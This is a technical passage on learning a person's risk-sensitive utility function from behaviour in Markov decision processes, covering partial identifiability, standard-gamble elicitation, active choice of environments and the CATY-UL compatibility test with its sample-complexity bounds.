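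The paper uses an environment with no chance in it to show that feasible utilities can be far apart. The demonstrator chooses a sure €200 over a sure €100 or nothing. Every increasing utility function fits this choice, including one with $U(1)=0.1$ and one with $U(1)=1.1$, which differ by 1 in the value they assign to the plan that yields €100. This is a weak test of what choices reveal, because attitudes to risk don't affect choices between certain outcomes. The earlier environment with the €100 and €50 payments is a stronger example. The choice there involved risk and excluded two thirds of the possible pairs of values, but the rejected action can still be worth almost nothing or almost 2, depending on which of the remaining utilities is the true one.

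### How far the counterexamples go

All of these results are existence proofs. Each gives an environment, a policy and two utilities for which something goes wrong, but none shows how often this would happen with real people. Some of the utilities are also implausible. A person with $U_1$ from the wide-gamble example would trade a sure €75 for a 1.1 per cent chance of €100.

The same failure can also occur with less extreme people. Suppose the long shot pays €100 with probability $q$ instead of 0.3, and let $t=\big(U(0.25)+U(0.75)\big)/U(1)$. The person prefers the wide gamble if $(1+t)/4$ exceeds $q$. At $q=0.45$, someone with the utility $G^2/2$ takes the long shot, while someone with a nearly linear, slightly convex utility keeps the wide gamble, even though both would have made the original choice.

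This calculation also shows how much observing the original choice improves prediction. Before seeing it, the observer knows only that $U$ is increasing, so $t$ can be anything between 0 and 2, and the prediction is uncertain for $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. After seeing it, the observer knows that $t$ is at most 1, and the uncertain range shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.5. For any long shot with $q$ outside that range, all the feasible utilities give the same prediction.

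How often the predictions conflict within the uncertain range depends on which utilities are likely. If every feasible pair of values for €25 and €75, relative to €100, is equally likely, two utilities drawn at random give conflicting predictions about 8 per cent of the time at $q=0.3$ and about 46 per cent at $q=0.45$. Real attitudes to risk are surely not spread so evenly, so these figures only show how strongly the rate of conflict depends on the new environment.

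Even when the feasible utilities predict different choices, an adviser can sometimes make a reasonably safe recommendation without knowing which utility is right. At $q=0.3$, always recommending the wide gamble loses less than 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 2, whichever feasible utility is true. Always recommending the long shot could lose almost 0.4.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this idea for unknown rewards in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They pick the decision whose worst loss across the feasible rewards is smallest. In a simulated driving task, they estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. The true difference in value is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82, whereas an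 estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64.

The same rule gives a poor result for valuing plans in the example with the sure €200. The plan that yields €100 could be worth anything between 0 and 2, so the safest estimate is 1, with a possible error of almost 1. The observer would have given the same answer before seeing any behaviour.

### Comparison with the ambiguity of rewards

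The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is unknown. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a test for whether this ambiguity matters. It is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in the intended application. The test assumes unlimited data, so watching the person for longer in the same environment cannot turn a failure into a pass.

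By this test, optimal behaviour reveals enough about the reward to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, so this result is consistent with the failure of imitation above. Under that assumption, a demonstrator who was indifferent between the sure €50 and the 9 per cent chance would sometimes take the chance. An observer who only ever saw them take the €50 could therefore exclude the utility that makes the two options equal, but not utilities that make the €50 only slightly better.

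Rewards are in one respect far more ambiguous than utilities. An observer can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it when the person leaves, a change known as potential shaping. The bonuses cancel over a whole run, so behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity remains however rich the data, even when people choose with a known kind of randomness. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also unconstrained wherever the person never goes, much as $U$ is nearly unconstrained at unreachable returns. In utility learning the reward is known, so the observer cannot reshape it.

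The difference is greatest when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. An inferred utility is always more constrained than that, because it must increase with the return. For example, when the long shot pays with probability 0.25 or less, the wide gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, so a person with any increasing utility function would prefer it.

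Perfectly consistent choices also hide how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose instead that the person sometimes picks the worse option, and that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal a constant $\alpha$ times the difference in expected utility. In the environment with the €100 and €50 payments, the frequency $P$ with which they take the €100 would then satisfy

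$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha\big(0.2+0.2\,U(1)-0.3\,U(1.5)\big).$$

This is an equation, whereas the consistent demonstrator's choices gave only an inequality. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that with sufficiently varied lotteries, such frequencies determine both $\alpha$ and the utility of every outcome exactly. In their analysis of noisy comparisons, Skalse and colleagues warn that such results rely heavily on unlimited data and the precise form of the noise.

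## How choices in several environments pin the utility down

An observer who has seen someone choose the wide gamble over the narrow one cannot tell whether that person would also prefer it to a long shot, but can find out by offering them the long shot. The first choice showed that $t=\big(U(0.25)+U(0.75)\big)/U(1)$ is at most 1. Suppose the long shot pays €100 with probability 0.3, as before. If the person keeps the wide gamble, $t$ is at least 0.2, and if they switch, it is at most 0.2. The two conflicting utilities in the earlier example have $t\approx0.015$ and $t\approx0.50$, so either choice rules out one of them.

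With $N$ environments, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets from each environment:

$$\mathcal{U}=\bigcap_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{U}_i.$$

A new environment only adds inequalities, so the set of feasible utilities shrinks or stays the same. A long shot with probability 0.375 would halve the remaining range of $t$, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. A long shot with a probability outside that range would teach the observer nothing. Observing a new environment is useful when the feasible utilities imply different choices there, which is also when predictions fail.

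Taking the intersection assumes that the person has the same utility function in every environment. If their caution varies with mood or setting, there may be no utility function that fits all their choices, in which case the intersection is empty.

### A standard gamble inside a Markov decision process

Lazzati and Metelli prove in Proposition 4.5 that choices in enough environments determine the utility function completely. Their proof uses the standard gamble, the question Stefánsson's interviewer asked: what chance of a better outcome would make you indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount?

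To build a choice between a certain return and a gamble inside an MDP, take three returns $a<b<c$. In the starting state, one action leads to a path of states whose rewards add up to $b$. The other leads with probability $q$ to a path with return $c$, and otherwise to a path with return $a$. Later actions don't affect the return, so only the first choice matters.

As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the gamble's expected utility rises steadily from $U(a)$ to $U(c)$. Since $U$ is strictly increasing, $U(b)$ lies between the two, and the gamble's value equals it at exactly one probability. Below that probability the person takes the sure return, and above it they gamble. At the crossing point both actions are optimal, which gives the equation

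$$U(b)=q\,U(c)+(1-q)\,U(a).$$

If the observer already knows $U(a)$ and $U(c)$, this equation gives $U(b)$. At the start the observer knows only $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, but no MDP of this kind can contain a gamble between returns of 0 and $H$. The first reward depends only on the starting state and the action, so it is the same whether the gamble succeeds or fails. Only the other $H-1$ rewards can differ, each by at most 1, so the two returns can differ by at most $H-1$.

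Lazzati and Metelli get around this by finding $U(1)$ first, from three overlapping gambles with indifference probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$U(1.5)=q_1H+(1-q_1)\,U(1),$$

$$U(1)=q_2\,U(1.5)+(1-q_2)\,U(0.5),$$

$$U(0.5)=q_3\,U(1).$$

There are three equations and three unknowns. Substituting for $U(1.5)$ and $U(0.5)$ in the middle equation gives

$$U(1)=\frac{q_1q_2}{q_1q_2+(1-q_2)(1-q_3)}\,H.$$

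Once $U(1)$ is known, a single gamble is enough to find the utility of any other return. The observer offers a return between 1 and $H$ against a gamble between 1 and $H$, and a return below 1 against a gamble between 0 and 1. This completes the proof.

In this example, $H=5$ and the person has utility $U(G)=\sqrt{5G}$, again with returns in hundreds of euros. The last column gives a risk-neutral person's answers for comparison.

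| Sure amount | Gamble | Indifference probability | If risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150 | €500, otherwise €100 | 0.182 | 0.125 |
| €100 | €150, otherwise €50 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| €50 | €100, otherwise nothing | 0.707 | 0.500 |

Here $q_1q_2\approx0.1029$ and $(1-q_2)(1-q_3)\approx0.1272$, so $U(1)\approx5\times0.1029/0.2301\approx2.236$, which matches the true value, $\sqrt5$. The risk-neutral answers correctly give $U(1)=1$. To find the utility of €300, the observer asks the person to choose between €300 and a gamble that pays either €500 or €100. The person is indifferent when the probability of €500 is about 0.592, so $U(3)\approx0.592\times5+0.408\times2.236\approx3.87$.

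Three equations are necessary when $H=2$, where the two outcomes of a gamble can differ by only €100. For longer processes there is a shorter route. The observer can offer a sure return of 1 against a gamble between 0 and $H-1$, then a sure return of $H-1$ against a gamble between 1 and $H$. If the indifference probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, these two questions give

$$U(1)=\frac{p_1p_2}{1-p_1+p_1p_2}\,H.$$

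For the person in the example, $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2\approx0.809$, which again gives 2.236.

### What the theorem demands

The proposition assumes that the observer sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible starting state, set of transition probabilities and reward function. A person who is exactly indifferent between two actions must therefore demonstrate both.

The proof doesn't require the observer to see the tie itself. One optimal choice in each environment is enough, because the tie occurs at the probability where the person switches from the sure return to the gamble. Since $U$ is continuous, the observer could also restrict the returns and probabilities to rational numbers, which makes the list of environments countable. The list can't be finite, because a finite list contains only finitely many possible returns, and between those returns the observer knows only that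 $U$ increases.

The observer also has to control the environment, but someone watching a driver or an investor usually can't set the probabilities and payoffs. An observer who can is in effect asking the person one question per MDP, because each constructed MDP contains only one meaningful choice and the remaining steps just deliver its outcome. Choices in ordinary environments may reveal more at a time. In the coin game, one complete policy gave six separate inequalities.

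### What a finite number of answers gives

With a limited number of questions, the observer can estimate each indifference probability by repeated halving. To estimate $q_1$, the observer first offers the person in the example a choice between €150 for certain and a gamble that pays €500 with probability 0.5 and €100 otherwise. The person gambles, so $q_1$ is at most 0.5. The person also gambles when the probability of €500 is 0.25, takes the €150 when it is 0.125, and gambles when it is 0.1875. These four answers place $q_1$ between 0.125 and 0.1875, and each further question halves the interval.

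The formula for $U(1)$ increases with each of the three probabilities, so the ends of their intervals give the lowest and highest possible values:

| Questions per probability | Questions in total | Range of $U(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.70 to 2.78 |
| 7 | 21 | 2.19 to 2.31 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.23 to 2.25 |

Errors in the probabilities produce larger errors in the estimate of $U(1)$. An error of 0.01 in $q_1$ changes $U(1)$ by about 0.068, the same error in $q_2$ by 0.050, and in $q_3$ by 0.042. If all three probabilities are 0.01 too high, the estimate is 2.40 instead of 2.24, an error of about 7 per cent. The shorter route is less sensitive, since the estimate rises by only about 0.065 if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0.01 too high.

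An error in $U(1)$ then causes smaller errors in the rest of the curve. The value of €300, $U(3)$, depends on $U(1)$ with a weight of 0.408, so an error of 0.16 in $U(1)$ adds about 0.065 to $U(3)$.

Estimating the whole curve takes many more questions. To find the utility at every multiple of €50 between €0 and €500, the observer needs nine indifference probabilities, one for each unknown value. At ten questions per probability, that takes 90 answers.

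Repeated halving also leads to questions that people find hard to answer consistently. By the tenth question about $q_1$, the difference between the sure €150 and the gamble is worth at most about 30 cents to the person, too little to expect anyone to notice. A wrong answer excludes the true probability from the interval, and no later question can recover it. But the most likely mistakes do little harm. If the person wrongly takes the €150 at a probability of 0.1875, where the gamble is better by less than €2, correct answers from then on lead to 0.1875 instead of 0.182, and the estimate of $U(1)$ is 2.27. A mistake on the first question would lead to an estimate of 3.45, but such a mistake is unlikely because the gamble is much better there.

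### Choosing the next environment

Repeated halving works when each question concerns one unknown number. In richer environments, the observer needs another way to decide what to show the person next. Researchers studied this problem, using different models of risk, before Lazzati and Metelli posed utility learning for MDPs.

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) deals with people who do not know the probabilities of events. In its model, a person considers a set of possible probability distributions and picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them. The set represents the person's attitude to risk, and a larger set means more caution. Each observed action lets the observer rule out distributions that can't belong to the set, but many actions are redundant because earlier ones have already ruled out the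 same distributions.

To avoid this, the observer influences which event happens next. For each possible event, Chen and colleagues' method simulates the person's possible reactions, works out the direction of the resulting cut, and compares it with the directions of earlier successful cuts. It then favours events likely to produce a cut in a new direction. They tested it on six randomly generated systems with simulated demonstrators, running 30 episodes of 100 steps on each. Predictions of the demonstrator's actions improved faster and varied less between episodes than with events drawn from a fixed distribution.

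Their evidence from people is much weaker. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that kept its speed, accelerated or braked every four seconds. A fixed distribution determined the car's behaviour, and the researchers checked afterwards what their method would have preferred. At the most informative moment for one participant, it would have given acceleration a probability of 0.42. The fixed distribution already gave it 0.4, so this shows almost no advantage. (The three published probabilities of the fixed distribution also add up to 1.1.)

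Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the observer choose the transition probabilities freely. Their intended application was automated financial advisers, which need to learn a client's attitude to risk from a few questions. In their model, a person judges a random cost by an average that gives more weight to worse outcomes. This average is built from conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining such a weighting with a cost function. For decisions that continue indefinitely, each candidate also has a discount factor. Markovian policies are optimal in that setting, so past earnings play no role in the model.

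Cheng and colleagues prove that any two different candidate utility functions lead to different choices in some environment. This requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, everyone prefers the action with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, whatever their attitude to risk.

Their criterion for choosing the next environment uses regret. Let $\Phi(a;G,i)$ be the extra risk that candidate $i$ would see in action $a$, compared with the best action in environment $G$. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the best actions for candidates $i$ and $j$, the environment's power to tell them apart is

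$$\Phi(a_j;G,i)\,\Phi(a_i;G,j).$$

The product is large only if each candidate's best action has high regret under the other candidate. (Cheng and colleagues minimise the negative of this product.) One version of the method picks the environment that best separates the two most probable candidates. Another averages the product over pairs of candidates drawn according to their current probabilities.

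The same criterion works for utility functions. In the wide-gamble example, if the long shot pays €100 with probability $q$, someone with the first of the two conflicting utilities would lose $1.99q-0.505$ by keeping the wide gamble, and someone with the second would lose $0.7475-1.99q$ by taking the long shot. The product of these losses is greatest at $q\approx0.315$. At $q=0.3$, the value in Lazzati and Metelli's counterexample, it is 94 per cent of the maximum.

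After each answer, the observer multiplies every candidate's probability by $e^{-k\Phi}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $\Phi$ is the regret of the person's action under that candidate, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the true candidate is on the list and the observer picks environments uniformly at random, its probability converges to 1. The proof doesn't cover environments selected by their criterion, for which the evidence comes from simulations.

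The single-decision simulations used 36 candidates, three outcomes, two actions and a pool of 500 environments. Over 25 runs, both versions of the criterion found the true candidate much faster than random selection, which took up to 5,000 rounds. Six binary choices could separate 36 candidates if suitable environments existed. The update rule causes part of the delay. With $k=4$, a candidate with a regret of 0.01 loses only about 4 per cent of its weight relative to a candidate with no regret, even though the answer contradicts it. A larger $k$ speeds up learning, but Cheng and colleagues warn that it can lead the observer to settle on the wrong candidate.

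Cheng and colleagues also tested a true parameter of 0.24, which was not among the candidates, 21 evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 0.9. The chosen environments led to a nearby candidate, while random selection never settled on one. They count this in favour of choosing environments. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between the candidates 0.22 and 0.26, so failing to decide between them may be the more accurate response.

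Offering more options per question can reduce the number of questions. Cheng and colleagues prove that, when the costs are known, there is a single environment in which every candidate utility function leads to a different action. For 36 candidates, their construction would need a menu of 36 gambles over 73 possible amounts. Few clients would read such a menu, let alone choose reliably from it.

The most direct successor, *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026), allows for unreliable answers. It keeps the finite list of candidates and the product of regrets, but considers a broader class of risk attitudes. It assumes that the person picks the better of two options with at least some fixed probability $\bar P$ above one half. The observer usually asks the question that best separates the two leading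 candidates but, with a small probability $\epsilon$, picks the two candidates to separate at random. Every answer that contradicts a candidate counts equally against it, however small the regret, so small regrets don't slow the learning as they do under the earlier rule.

With $L$ candidates, Liu and colleagues prove that after $m$ questions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight left on wrong candidates is at most

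$$(L-1)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\epsilon(2\bar P-1)\kappa}{L(L-1)}\,m+2\kappa\sqrt{2m\,a_m}\Big),\qquad a_m=\ln\frac{(L-1)\pi^2m^2}{6\delta},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the speed of learning. In the long run this falls almost exponentially, whereas they describe the method of Cheng and colleagues as converging at roughly the inverse square root of the number of questions. The long run is very long, however. With ten candidates, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\bar P=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound says nothing until the person has answered more than 100 million questions. It is so loose because the proof counts only the random questions that target a particular pair of candidates, about one in 450. It guarantees that the method eventually works, but gives no useful estimate of how long an interview should be.

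The assumption about $\bar P$ also conflicts with repeated halving, whose questions approach the point where the person is indifferent between the options. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed pool of questions in which the options are never equally good under any candidate utility. They also prove that the power to separate two similar candidates shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance between them, so they recommend a short list of clearly different types. That suits an adviser who wants to sort clients into a few risk profiles, but an observer who wants the whole curve of $U$ would have to separate utilities that are arbitrarily close.

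*CRED* (2026) describes an environment design method that selects transition probabilities and pairs of trajectories to learn as much as possible about a person's reward function from their preferences. The person compares completed trajectories, so the answers involve no risk. If the rewards were already known, the answers would reveal nothing about the shape of $U$, so a version for learning $U$ would need people to compare gambles or policies instead.

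## Testing whether a candidate utility fits the behaviour

An observer usually has a limited number of recorded runs rather than the demonstrator's complete policy, and often has only estimates of the transition probabilities. Membership in the feasible set is then a poor test, because the set is defined by exact inequalities and a tiny estimation error can move a candidate utility into or out of it. CATY-UL (Compatibility for Utility Learning), the first of Lazzati and Metelli's two algorithms, instead measures how badly a candidate fits and accepts it if the misfit is small enough.

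### A score in place of a yes or no

The measure of misfit is non-compatibility, the expected utility that the observed behaviour loses against the best policy under the candidate $U$:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(U)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(G)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}[U(G)].$$

A candidate scores zero exactly when it belongs to the feasible set. With $N$ environments, the observer adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold $\Delta$. The candidates that pass form the relaxed feasible set:

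$$\mathcal U_\Delta=\Big\{U:\ \sum_{i=1}^N \overline{\mathcal C}_i(U)\le\Delta\Big\}.$$

The threshold allows for small mistakes. A strict test can rule out the demonstrator's true utility because of one careless choice, but the relaxed test keeps it in the set as long as the total loss from the demonstrator's mistakes is at most $\Delta$.

Both utilities fitted the person's choice of the wide gamble over the narrow one. If the person also prefers the wide gamble to a 30 per cent chance of €100, the first utility scores 0.597 − 0.505 = 0.092 and the second scores 0. A threshold of 0.05 rejects the first utility, while a threshold of 0.1 keeps both, to allow for the possibility that the person made a mistake.

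The idea first appeared in work on learning rewards, in Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024). Their *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extended it to demonstrators who make mistakes. In their example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1.

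A graded score also takes less data to estimate than the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues consider a one-step problem with $S$ states and two actions, in which the first action earns an unknown reward $\theta$ between −1 and 1 in every state and the second earns nothing. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If they take the second action in just one state, only $\theta=0$ is feasible, so an observer who wants the feasible set must check every state. But when the states are equally likely, that one exception raises the score of a positive $\theta$ only from 0 to $\theta/S$. With 1,000 states, an observer who misses it gets the score wrong by at most 0.001.

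### Four candidates and several thresholds

In the earlier two-action choice, the demonstrator chose the action that returns €100, €150 or €200 (with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1) over the one that returns €100 or €150 (with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8). Here are the scores of four candidate utilities, with $G$ in hundreds of euros. The last column gives the difference between the two actions' certainty equivalents.

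| Candidate | Chosen action | Other action | Score | Loss in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 1.3500 | 1.4000 | 0.0500 | €5.00 |
| $G^2/2$ | 0.9625 | 1.0000 | 0.0375 | €2.68 |
| $G^3/4$ | 0.7219 | 0.7250 | 0.0031 | €0.21 |
| $G^4/8$ | 0.5664 | 0.5313 | 0 | none |

A threshold of 0 accepts only $G^4/8$. Raising it to 0.01 adds $G^3/4$, raising it to 0.04 adds $G^2/2$, and raising it to 0.05 adds the straight line. The scores of increasing utilities can approach 0.4 here but not exceed it, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts all of them.

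With a threshold of $\Delta$, the choice excludes a share $(2-5\Delta)^2/6$ of the possible pairs of values for €100 and €150. This share is two thirds without a threshold, 63 per cent at $\Delta = 0.01$ and 51 per cent at $\Delta = 0.05$.

A low score doesn't always mean the candidate nearly explains the behaviour. The risk-averse curve $\sqrt{2G}$ scores 0.0368, slightly less than $G^2/2$ does, yet a person with that curve would lose the equivalent of €6.07 by making the observed choice. An extreme case is a curve that rises to 1.98 at €100 and then in a straight line to 2 at €200. Every return in this environment lies on the straight part, so a person with this curve would rank the policies exactly as a risk-neutral person would and lose the same €5. But the curve scores 0.001, while the risk-neutral candidate scores 0.05.

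So a threshold of 0.01 accepts one of these two candidates and rejects the other, although they agree about every policy in the environment. This happens because the scale, set by $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, leaves some curves nearly flat over the returns that matter, so any mistake reduces expected utility only slightly under those curves. Dividing the score by the best expected utility, as Lazzati and Metelli do in their experiments, doesn't help here. Comparing certainty equivalents would treat the two curves alike.

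### How CATY-UL computes the score

CATY-UL takes a candidate $U$, the recorded runs, a threshold $\Delta$ and a grid step $\epsilon_0$. In each environment it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample every action in every state and step equally often, and use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Add up the rewards in each recorded run, and place the resulting returns on a grid to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution.
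3. Average $U$ over that distribution to estimate the demonstrator's expected utility.
4. Round every reward to the grid, then use backward induction on the enlarged state space to find the highest expected utility under the estimated transitions.
5. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 4.

The algorithm then adds up the differences across environments and accepts $U$ if the total is at most $\Delta$. The transition samples don't depend on the candidate, so the observer collects them once and reuses them.

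Suppose the observer of the two-action choice has 200 recorded runs, of which 84 return €100, 95 return €150 and 21 return €200. The observer also samples each action 200 times. For the action that pays €100 first, 82 samples return €100, 98 return €150 and 20 return €200. For the other action, 36 samples return €100 and 164 return €150. Under the straight-line utility, the demonstrator's estimated expected utility is 1.3425 and the best estimated value is 1.41. The estimated score is the difference, 0.0675.

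| Candidate | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| $G^2/2$ | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| $G^3/4$ | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| $G^4/8$ | 0 | −0.002 |

With these data, a threshold of 0.01 wrongly rejects $G^3/4$. The last estimate is negative, although a true score can never be, because the two expected utilities come from separate samples and the demonstrator can therefore seem to do better than the best policy. A feasible candidate's estimate can just as easily be slightly above zero, so a threshold of exactly 0 would often reject the true utility.

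### Why the algorithm needs a grid

With exact rewards, the enlarged state space can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. For example, if step $h$ gives a reward of either 0 or $2^{-h}$, every sequence of rewards has a different sum, so 20 steps produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible returns. Lazzati and Metelli put the worst case at around $(SA)^H$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

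Following Wu and Xu, they solve this by rounding each reward to the nearest multiple of $\epsilon_0$. The running total is then always a multiple of $\epsilon_0$ too, so there are at most about $H/\epsilon_0$ possible totals, however many sequences lead to them. In the 20-step example, setting $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$ leaves at most 2,001 totals.

Rounding errors can add up over a run. With a step of 0.1, ten rewards of 0.04 all round to zero, so the planner computes a return of 0 instead of 0.4. The coin game avoids this problem because its rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 are all multiples of 0.2, so a grid with 21 points represents every total exactly.

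The demonstrator's returns go onto the grid differently, through the categorical projection from distributional reinforcement learning. It splits the probability of a return between the two nearest grid points, giving more to the closer one. On a grid with a step of 0.5, a return of 1.4 puts 20 per cent of its probability on 1 and 80 per cent on 1.5, which keeps the average at 1.4. Computing expected utility from the split probabilities is the same as replacing $U$ with straight lines between its values at the grid points. For the curve $2\sqrt G$, this values a return of 1.4 at 2.360 instead of 2.366.

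### The guarantee

Theorem 5.1 states how much data CATY-UL needs. It covers candidates whose slope is at most $L$, meaning that $|U(x)-U(y)|\le L|x-y|$ for any two returns. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error in the total score, $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure, $\tau^E$ the number of recorded runs per environment and $\tau$ the number of transition samples per environment. The symbol $\widetilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and some logarithms. For one candidate, the theorem requires

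$$\tau^E\ge\widetilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{N^2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac N\delta\Big),\qquad \tau\ge\widetilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{N^2SAH^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{SAHNL}{\delta\epsilon}\Big).$$

For any larger set of candidates, including all curves with slope at most $L$, it requires

$$\tau^E\ge\widetilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{N^4H^4L^2}{\epsilon^4}\ln\frac{HNL}{\delta\epsilon}\Big),\qquad \tau\ge\widetilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{N^2SAH^5}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\ln\frac{SAHN}{\delta}\Big)\Big).$$

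Suppose CATY-UL has this much data and uses a grid step of $\epsilon_0=\epsilon^2/(72HL^2N^2)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every threshold $\Delta\ge0$, it accepts every candidate with a true total score of at most $\Delta-\epsilon$ and rejects every candidate with a score above $\Delta+\epsilon$.

The theorem gives no guarantee for candidates with scores between those two. If $\Delta$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, it doesn't guarantee that any candidate will be accepted, because no score is negative. To be confident of accepting the utility of a perfectly consistent demonstrator, an observer should therefore set $\Delta$ to at least $\epsilon$. With $\Delta=\epsilon$, accepted candidates may have scores of up to $2\epsilon$.

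The slope limit excludes some familiar curves, such as the square-root curve, which is infinitely steep at zero and so isn't allowed by any value of $L$. With $H=5$, replacing the part of $\sqrt{5G}$ below €5 with a straight line reduces the maximum slope to 10 and changes the curve by at most 0.125. Setting $L=1$ allows only the straight line, because a curve that rises from 0 to $H$ over a distance of $H$ must be steeper than 1 somewhere if it is flatter than 1 anywhere else.

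### Where the requirements come from

The proof bounds the error in the demonstrator's expected utility and the error in the best achievable expected utility, then adds the two bounds. Each bound has a sampling part and a grid part. The table gives the bounds for one environment, leaving out constants and some logarithms in the first two rows. Here $n=\tau/(SAH)$ is the number of samples for each combination of state, action and step.

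| Source of error | One candidate | Many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of recorded runs | $H\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/\tau^E}$ | $H\sqrt{H\ln(1/\delta)/(\epsilon_0\tau^E)}$ |
| Estimated transitions | $\sqrt{H^3\ln(SAH/\delta)/n}$ | $H^2\sqrt{(S+\ln(SAH/\delta))/n}$ |
| Splitting returns between grid points | $L\sqrt{2H\epsilon_0}$ | $L\sqrt{2H\epsilon_0}$ |
| Rounding rewards | $HL\epsilon_0$ | $HL\epsilon_0$ |

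Lazzati and Metelli allow each sampling error a third of $\epsilon$, and the two grid errors share the remaining third. The amount of data needed per environment depends on the number of environments, $N$, because the errors add up and each environment may contribute only $\epsilon/N$. Testing a single candidate in ten environments takes 100 times as much data per environment as testing it in one. An observer who cares about the average score across environments can let $\epsilon$ grow with $N$ and avoid most of this increase.

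If a single candidate is fixed before the observer collects the data, the estimated transitions only have to predict the average value of the next situation. The number of samples this takes for each action in each state barely depends on the number of states, $S$, so the total grows in proportion to $S$. To cover all candidates at once, the proof requires the whole distribution over next states to be accurate. That distribution has $S$ probabilities, so the total grows in proportion to $S^2$.

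The fourth power of $\epsilon$ arises similarly. The proof treats the utility at each grid point as a separate unknown, and the number of grid points grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Multiplying this by the usual $1/\epsilon^2$ for estimating an average gives $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the permitted error then requires 16 times as many recorded runs, compared with four times as many for one candidate.

### What the numbers mean in practice

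Consider one environment with five steps, four states and three actions, and let $L=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. These are the leading terms of the theorem, without constants or logarithms:

| | One candidate | Many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 2,500 | 25 million |
| Transition samples | 750,000 | 15 million |

A simulator can easily produce 15 million transition samples, but nobody will play a five-step game 25 million times. Even testing one candidate takes about 49,000 runs when the constants are included and $\delta$ is 0.05.

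The prescribed grid is also very fine. With $L=1$, which covers only the straight line, it has about 180,000 points and a step of about 0.000028, or roughly a quarter of a cent if one unit is €100. The number of points rises to 720,000 with $L=2$ and 18 million with $L=10$.

Much of this comes from the proof, whose bound for splitting returns between grid points, $L\sqrt{2H\epsilon_0}$, is far from tight. The projection never moves probability by more than one grid step, so it can't change the expected utility by more than $L\epsilon_0$. With this simpler bound, a step of $\epsilon/(3NL(H+1))$ keeps the grid errors within the same third of $\epsilon$. For $L=1$ the grid then needs about 900 points instead of 180,000.

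The fourth power of $\epsilon$ is avoidable too. For any utility that increases from 0 to $H$, the error in expected utility is at most $H$ times the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions of the return. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds that gap independently of the utility, so the 49,000 runs that are enough for one candidate are also enough for all increasing candidates at once.

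That is still a worst-case number, and real problems can need fewer runs. To tell the straight line from $G^3/4$ in the two-action choice, the observer could set $\Delta$ halfway between their scores, which leaves an $\epsilon$ of about 0.023. The worst-case calculation for one candidate then gives about 144,000 recorded runs. But under the straight line, the demonstrator's returns have a standard deviation of only 0.32, so about 8,400 runs would estimate their average equally well.

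CATY-UL also ignores useful information in the demonstrator's actions, because it uses only the returns of the recorded runs. In the two-action choice, a single run shows which action the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator always takes the same action, the observer can estimate that action's return distribution from the transition samples, with no further demonstrations. In longer environments, the observer would need to see the demonstrator's choice in every situation the demonstrator reaches reasonably often, which still takes far less data than seeing each choice thousands of times.

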